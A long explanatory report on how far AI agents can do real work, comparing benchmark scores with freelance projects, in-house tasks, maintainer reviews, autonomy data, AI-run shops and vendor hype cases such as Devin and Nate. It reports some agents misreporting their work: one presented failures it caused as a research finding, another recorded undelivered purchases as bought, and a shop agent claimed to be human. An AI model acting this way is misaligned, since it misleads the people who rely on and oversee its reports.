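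Even Fable 5 failed on more than four projects in five. Its engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but a client would reject it because the prongs holding the stone were so crude. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the 15.8% figure describes the best agents of summer 2026 and probably understates what the best agents of December can do.

### An AI judge that was too generous

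Paying people to inspect 240 projects for every new model is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. The agent opened both sets of files in the appropriate applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human inspectors' rate of about 3%.

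They then ran the AI judge on two models it had not seen. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Its pass rates were 2.9 and 2.3 times the human ones. Anyone who had only the AI judge's verdicts would have concluded that agents could already do nearly a fifth of the projects, a level no model had reached. The judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could be useful for tracking which model is ahead.

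One project shows how such errors arise. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that did not match it. An evaluator has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice the problem, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. The new critic may also have contributed, since work revised until it satisfies one AI could easily satisfy another that misses the same flaws. Whatever the cause, a grader calibrated on last year's models can be badly wrong about this year's models.

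### Longer projects were not harder

The developers also recorded how long each project had taken the professional. Success rates were flat or rose slightly with human time, whereas METR's time horizons are based on success falling as tasks take people longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that a time horizon would describe the results poorly.

The agents could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or play-testing a real-time game, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. Time may be a reasonable guide to difficulty within software, where a longer task usually has more steps that depend on one another. Across architecture, music and animation, the kind of work seems to matter more than the amount. The curves are rough, though, because there are at most 38 successes to divide among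 several project lengths, and the pattern could change as models improve.

A horizon measured in one field can be misleading when applied to another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10 of the 240 projects in the index, although its 50% horizon on METR's tests, about 12 hours, was close to the median project length. If that horizon applied to work in general, the model should have completed around half of the projects.

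### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Freelance projects come with everything the worker needs, but most employees have to find out what is wanted and where things are. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would receive. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

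In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would use to assess an employee's work. But Epoch would have sent back every task for revision if a person had submitted it, and the requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work.

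In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The write-up would have misled a human reviewer who trusted it. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite receiving many examples of Epoch's house style, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple chart. Mantell and Stewart report that the strongest models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

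Before calculating the scores, Epoch removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. The staff also began to automate part of their daily chart-making. This is evidence of automation, but it also affects how to read the headline, because a test that drops each task once a model can do it will keep showing that models can't do the tasks that remain.

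The researchers concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two newest, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a narrow basis for conclusions about office work in general, but the two models with the best benchmark averages still needed supervision on these ordinary assignments.

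### Code that passes the tests

Agents are strongest at software, and METR has checked whether their benchmark scores there carry over to real work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent changes the code, and a program runs the project's tests to see whether the change works. In an actual project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

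In March 2026 METR published the decisions of four maintainers from three of these projects, who had reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary even for good work. METR therefore scaled the scores so that a 68% approval rate counted as 100%, and a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

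After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed every automatic test. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the automatic tests did. Some changes were rejected only because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

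METR notes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results for late 2026 could be quite different. Maintainers' approval seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but when METR counted only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points and could have been chance.

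An agent that scored 60% on this benchmark could often get most of the way to resolving a project's problems, which may be very useful to a maintainer with time to review the code. But the score did not mean that the agent could resolve 60% of the problems to the maintainers' satisfaction.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, rather than constructed tests like those above. According to a summary in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

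The averages hide large differences between kinds of task. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

A rate of 46% does not mean that the other 54% of tasks failed, because the agent may have finished some of them after a person stepped in. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, data OpenAI released in September indicated that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The doubling since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, and people who learn which tasks suit an agent will get better results from the same model.

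OpenAI's researchers evidently still find the agents valuable. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, the researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

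### Naam's comparison and the reply to it

Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with companies' own data, using OpenAI's report as one of his two sources. Besides the 133-fold gap for September, he reports that, at 80% success, matched models' estimated horizons on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

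The larger ratio is based on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is hard to reconcile with METR's own results. If success declined with task length as gradually as it did for GPT-5, a model with that horizon would have a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. METR's November update reportedly gave recent models a 50% horizon of about one working week. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are safer to use and still very large.

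The result also depends on using an 80% success rate, and applying METR's curve to OpenAI's published percentages shows how much. The last two rows of this table are a rough calculation that assumes typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
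| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The same four percentages imply a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, and an 80% horizon that hardly moved. The agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and holds down the 80% horizon, as METR had warned could happen. These 80% values are also guesses about tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. Naam's finding of slow growth may be correct at 80%, but it does not show how fast the agents are progressing in general.

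The task length at which agents succeed half the time is a working week on METR's tests but about two and a quarter hours inside OpenAI. This roughly 18-fold gap exists partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while an assignment from a researcher may be vague, depend on last week's conversation or turn out to be a bad idea.

The human times are not comparable either, since METR's contractors are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates are for a code base its staff know well. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. If so, an internal horizon of two hours would be much longer on METR's scale, and the difference in human times would explain part of the gap. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

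Some assignments may also be impossible, which Naam lists among the objections he has answered. METR's tasks have known solutions, but a researcher can ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work. A human colleague would not succeed at every assignment either, and OpenAI reports no human success rate to compare with its percentages.

These differences are a good defence of METR's measurements. But Naam's argument still succeeds against using the graph to predict what agents will do in an office, because offices are full of vague assignments in large code bases.

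### Why scores and work differ

The most common explanation for the gap is again that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. The results at Epoch fit this explanation, since the models did well at coding and data analysis and badly at designing experiments. OpenAI's figures fit it less well. Code for running a model is at least partly checkable, yet the agents succeeded at it only a quarter of the time, far less often than at watching training runs for problems. A program can test whether such code runs and how fast it is, but perhaps not everything else a large production system requires.

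Missing context is another possible explanation. An experienced employee knows which data set is unreliable, what the team tried last year and how the boss likes a chart to look, and the instructions include little of this. That probably explains some of the trouble inside OpenAI and some of the rejected code. It explains less of the results on the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief and its files contained enough information to complete the job. Supplying the context doesn't always help either, as Fable 5.1's cluttered graphic showed.

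Standards of quality matter in all of these cases, because benchmarks often give credit for a result that works, while a client or an editor wants one with nothing seriously wrong with it. If a job has ten separate requirements and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time, it will meet all ten in only 60% of jobs, assuming the errors are independent. At 65% per requirement, roughly what the leaders achieved at Epoch, it would meet all ten in about 1%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would be less extreme, but an agent can still look competent in every part of a job and rarely deliver one that a client would accept. Complete successes can also become common quite suddenly, since at 99% per requirement, 90% of jobs would be flawless.

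Finally, agents have been poor at using a computer as people do, by looking at the screen and clicking. Much freelance work is done in graphical programs for video, 3D design or sound, and an agent that cannot use them well also cannot check its own work. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through text commands and two when it controlled a graphical desktop. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not see and correct their mistakes, especially in architecture, games and web development.

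This weakness is fading quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer use, up from 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about half the time per task. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart connect this with computer-based work because the models have to click the right things on the screen over a long game. The freelance scores from July predate GPT-6 Astra, so a new round of the index would be most likely to show a jump in design and video projects. Better computer use would do little to improve the code that METR's maintainers rejected, because writing it did not require a graphical screen.

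## How much do agents do without human help, and how reliably?

Agents get no human help in METR's tests or the Remote Labor Index, whereas OpenAI's researchers step in when an agent gets stuck. Readers cannot tell from a success rate alone whether an agent could get human help.

Feng and colleagues criticise agent benchmarks for concentrating on how accurately a task gets done. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human help an agent had. Suppose two companies use agents to pay invoices, and 95% of payments are correct at both. At one company, an employee checks every payment and corrects one in five, so the agent alone would have got only 75% right. At the other, nobody checks a payment unless a supplier complains.

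Evaluators can measure an agent's autonomy by counting how often a person has to intervene in each task, or by timing how long the agent runs before it stops or someone stops it. They can also record what share of its actions a person approves, and whether the agent, its user, a customer or nobody notices its mistakes.

All of these measures can mislead. Users intervene less often when an agent improves, but also when they stop paying attention. A slow agent runs longer than a fast one doing the same work. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may not be reading what they approve. Mistakes that nobody notices leave no record, so an evaluator can count them only by rechecking the work.

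### Anthropic's data from real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees only individual tool calls in the API traffic.

The median unattended run in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

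The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It also contrasts these runs with METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but concedes that the two are not comparable, because a time horizon measures how long tasks take people.

The inference is plausible, but run length is weak evidence for it. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month, so the figure probably depends partly on who is using the product. A long run may also mean the agent is stuck, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers letting its agents run longer.

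Figures from Anthropic's own staff are better support. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, the success figure relies on Claude's ratings of both task difficulty and session success, and the staff of an AI company are hardly typical users.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic warns that this pattern may not hold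 in other fields, because code is unusually easy to test, while checking a legal argument can take as much expertise as writing it.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while users' most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). These figures don't measure how many errors neither the agent nor the user caught.

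Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

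Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may also review the results later, which Anthropic can't see. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and jobs that need more calls carry more weight in the data. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades were real. All the data came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

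In a later report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and put average use of the product at 20 hours a week. A person may have been watching for most of those hours, though. OpenAI's count of human interventions measures agents' independence more directly, and it indicates that long tasks usually still involved a person, even at a leading AI company.

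### How errors add up over a long run

An error rate that is tolerable on a short task can make an agent fail most long ones, because each step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, every step is essential and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes 20 steps only 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes 20 steps 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

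This calculation underestimates how often agents succeed if they notice and fix their errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but catches and fixes four out of five of them, only 1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Some steps can also fail without ruining the task. For example, a useless web search usually wastes only a little time.

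How well an agent can correct its errors depends on the work. In software, a program that fails usually produces an error message within seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts this with long-range planning, where nobody can check whether a plan was the best available and an early error affects every later step. The simple calculation is therefore a reasonable warning about unnoticed errors, but it is a poor forecast for coding agents because they can run their own tests.

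### Two agents with the same average

A success rate of 80% can describe very different agents. One might succeed 80% of the time on every task, with a fresh chance of failure on each attempt. Another might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Giving each agent eight attempts at every task separates them:

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks |
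|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one success in eight | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Tasks with eight successes in eight | 17% | 80% |

Researchers call the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in eight attempts pass@8, and the share it completes all eight times pass^8. The inconsistent agent is more useful if a program can test each attempt and attempts are cheap, because its owner can rerun it until it succeeds, and it will eventually complete nearly every task. If nobody checks the results, the consistent agent is safer because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

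Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In METR's tests, agents usually either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one. Inconsistency may matter more in customer service than in METR's technical tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. A passenger it refuses has reason to complain, even if the agent's average is good.

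### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

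Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its work. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

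Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where agents can approach tasks in many more ways. Agents that completed a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used also varied widely.

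Most models coped well when a tool failed, which supports the view that agents can repair errors. But a broken tool usually returns an error message, so it is easier to detect than a wrong conclusion. Recent models were better *calibrated*, meaning that an agent reporting 80% confidence was closer to being right 80% of the time. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and some of the newest were worse. A user of such an agent would know roughly how many answers were wrong but not which ones to check.

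Rewording a request without changing its meaning also still hurt performance, particularly on GAIA, where several models did much worse. Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking the airline's rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score rose slowly partly because of how the researchers built it. Several models already had nearly perfect scores for coping with tool failures and changed data formats, so those parts of the average had little room to rise. The formula for consistency of outcomes also rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1. A newer model that solves the same task in three attempts out of five gets only 0.04, although it is more useful.

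This property may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Pass^k also matters when deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, because it counts only repeated success.

The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and an AI judge to assess safety. The newest models it covered include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The study provides good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring consistency or self-knowledge, but weaker evidence of exactly how far reliability lags behind accuracy.

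Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from 100% accurate on realistic tasks, though they acknowledge that an agent that reached 100% would be perfectly consistent. They add that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. This would explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes.

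### A shop run by an AI agent

Most tests of agents last minutes or hours, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began with a trial of about a month. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

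In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to instructing the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also notes that its employees had begun to tire of haggling, so the test had become easier too.

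Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". A second agent is a weak safeguard if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

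People caught the serious errors. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea when a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire. Claudius still had to check with a human before buying anything. Anthropic concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to stock the shelves and to get them out of situations like these.

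Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent had improved at ordinary trading, but customers could still exploit it.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying he didn't think humans could run Anthropic's office vending machine much better than the AI agent did. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this claim along with a less flattering test at Fortune, where about 25 journalists asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation, but it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It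 then ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived in time, so the job would count towards the agent's success rate despite these errors.

Andon Labs has since tried a harder setting, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude models, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while employees greet customers and fill the shelves. Five months after the shop opened, Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports. New shops often lose money at first, and there is no similar human-run shop to compare it with, so the loss alone is not strong evidence against the agent.

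In August Luna, an AI store manager, decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed a reminder of the relevant policy, which it had written itself. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Petersson had described such businesses as having no human decision-makers, but a human had the final say on this dismissal.

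The staff also dealt with Luna's smaller errors. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignored its requests to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he also said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

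## How do companies present their agents?

Companies that sell agents often don't mention the people who help run the agents. Petersson, for example, left these people out when describing shops as having no human decision-makers. Buyers might pay less if they knew about them.

### Who gains from a claim of autonomy

A product that replaces a worker competes on price with the worker's salary rather than with other software. Cognition charged $500 a month for its coding agent, Devin, when it opened sales to the public in December 2024, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. That price is high for a programming tool but far below a programmer's salary. The large software companies Salesforce and Oracle have put billions of dollars into agents in the hope of higher margins, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects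 will be scrapped* (2025).

A start-up is worth more if it can grow without hiring, and its existing shareholders gain when the next investors pay more for it. Those shareholders therefore have a reason to repeat the founder's claims, although they also lose money if the claims turn out to be false.

Some buyers want to look modern. Gartner (2025), a technology research and advisory firm, surveyed managers responsible for marketing technology and found that 81% were testing agents or had already introduced them. Of that group, 89% expected significant business benefits, yet half of the managers said their organisations lacked the technical foundations that agents need. A manager who has announced an agent project to the board also has a reason to describe its results favourably.

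Analyst firms such as Gartner earn money by helping buyers decide which vendor claims to believe. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of a scholarly book on hype in the digital economy, describes how vendors hire specialists who coach them to present products in the analysts' categories. Analysts also question the vendors and get some of them to moderate their claims. This could make vendors' claims more or less accurate, because a vendor that expects hard questions may become more careful or may just rehearse better answers.

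### How vendors make a product look autonomous

A filmed demonstration shows an agent succeeding once, but not how many attempts failed, how the company chose the task or what help a person gave between cuts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 14% of tasks, roughly Devin's score on its best-known test. If its maker films it on ten tasks and the results are independent, the company has a 78% chance of getting at least one success it can use in a video.

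Some companies have allegedly gone further than choosing the best take. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws, accused the truck maker Nikola of publishing a misleading video that appeared to show a prototype driving along a road when it was rolling downhill. Nikola agreed to a $125 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

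Benchmark scores are better evidence than a video, but the company still chooses the test, the conditions and the competitors in the comparison. It can leave out the most relevant competitor even if every number on the chart is correct.

Companies that give agents job titles such as "AI employee" claim much more than any benchmark score can support. A human software engineer asks what an unclear request means, notices when an assignment is a bad idea and is still responsible for mistakes months later. Benchmarks mostly test separate tasks, and even the Remote Labor Index does not test communication with the client.

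A company can also have people do work that it attributes to AI. Many companies employ people to take over when software gets stuck, which is normal, but it becomes deceptive when a company hides how often this happens. Customers may not be able to tell from using the product, because the result can look the same either way.

Executives' forecasts can't be tested until the date they predict. Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce in 2025 was also vague, because there is no agreed definition of what counts as joining the workforce.

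### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

Cognition introduced Devin on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) called it a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. The announcement also reported that Devin had done real jobs on Upwork, and it invited readers to join a waiting list under the heading "Hire Devin".

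The main evidence was a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, the larger set of open-source software problems from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says Devin attempted a random 570 of the 2,294 problems, with a limit of 45 minutes each, and solved 79. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model given a list of the files to change.

That was a real advance, far too large to be chance. But the earlier systems were language models that proposed a change without running the code, whereas Devin could run tests, read the errors and try again. Some of its lead therefore came from being able to test and revise its work. Cognition acknowledged that the results were not strictly comparable and used the stronger earlier figure in its chart. The comparison also lacked newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, as The Decoder's *Cognition unveils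 AI powered software developer Devin for better programming* pointed out.

The Upwork demonstration was less sound. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, examined the video and concluded that Devin had not done the job the client advertised. Devin had made errors in its own code and then fixed them. Viewers who couldn't tell where the errors came from could easily have taken the repairs for skilled work. The client later released a video supporting Brown.

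Three researchers at Answer.AI, an AI research and development lab, then used Devin for a month on their own work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, listed all 20 tasks with their results:

| Kind of task | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
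| Changing an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **14** |

Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets with a few minutes of human attention. On another task, it spent more than a day trying to do something that the hosting service Railway does not support. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

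The team was particularly troubled that it could not predict which tasks would succeed. All three successes came on tasks that did not involve an existing code base, but this is weak evidence of a pattern. With so few successes, that split would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Twenty tasks are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. The observed rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool central to Answer.AI's work, so a company with more conventional software might have had better results.

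Cognition exaggerated Devin's abilities in the job title and the video, but the trial was consistent with the company's benchmark score. Devin had failed 86% of the SWE-bench problems, so anyone who read the technical report had good reason to expect mostly failures.

Another early customer came to find Devin more useful but still saw its limits. In *Testing Devin* (2024), tuliren, a blogger at the AI company Liquid AI, described spending $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin fully completed only the simplest and partly completed another. By April 2025, tuliren had bought a personal subscription and, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. The engineer still had to finish Devin's work, and Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex.

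Devin could be worth $500 a month to someone even if it was not a software engineer. Parts of the launch announcement were hype in March 2024, but they would be easier to defend today because coding agents have improved greatly.

### Nate and its alleged hidden workforce

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018, before language-model agents existed. Its app was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping site. After a customer pressed "buy" on a pair of trainers, for example, the AI would choose the size, enter the payment and delivery details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases, and allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%.

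Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases automatically. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly placed the orders by hand. In late 2021 Saniger allegedly had engineers build simple bots to help them, although he had told investors that Nate did not use bots.

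According to the indictment, Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million. The SEC filed a civil case at the same time, and its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) lists the amount as over $42 million.

If the allegations are true, the usual checks would have failed. Investors asked about automation and allegedly received false answers. Nate also allegedly gave their orders priority so that the purchases would go smoothly. An investor who tested the app by buying something would have received the goods without learning whether software or a person had placed the order. Nate had an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. In June 2022 a news article questioned the company's use of AI, and Nate collapsed about a year later.

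None of this has been proved in court. Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel said both cases were in their early stages, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. The firm considers it the first case over AI disclosures to move towards a trial rather than a settlement. A verdict would help clarify how far fraud law reaches, since companies that settle usually neither admit nor deny the allegations.

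### Air AI and the promise of replacing staff

Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives. It also sold business coaching, a package of services called an Access Card and licences to resell its services. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company and its three owners in August 2025.

The FTC alleged that since at least February 2023 they had falsely promised customers large earnings, in some cases millions of dollars. It alleged that they had also guaranteed refunds, typically to anyone who did not earn two or three times their investment within a set number of months, but rarely paid them. Some customers allegedly lost as much as $250,000.

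Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The FTC reported no admission by the company or its owners, so its account of their conduct remains an allegation. They agreed to a proposed order that bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. The order includes an $18 million judgment, but most of it is suspended because they could not pay. They owe $50,000, a fifth of the largest loss in the complaint, unless the suspension ends.

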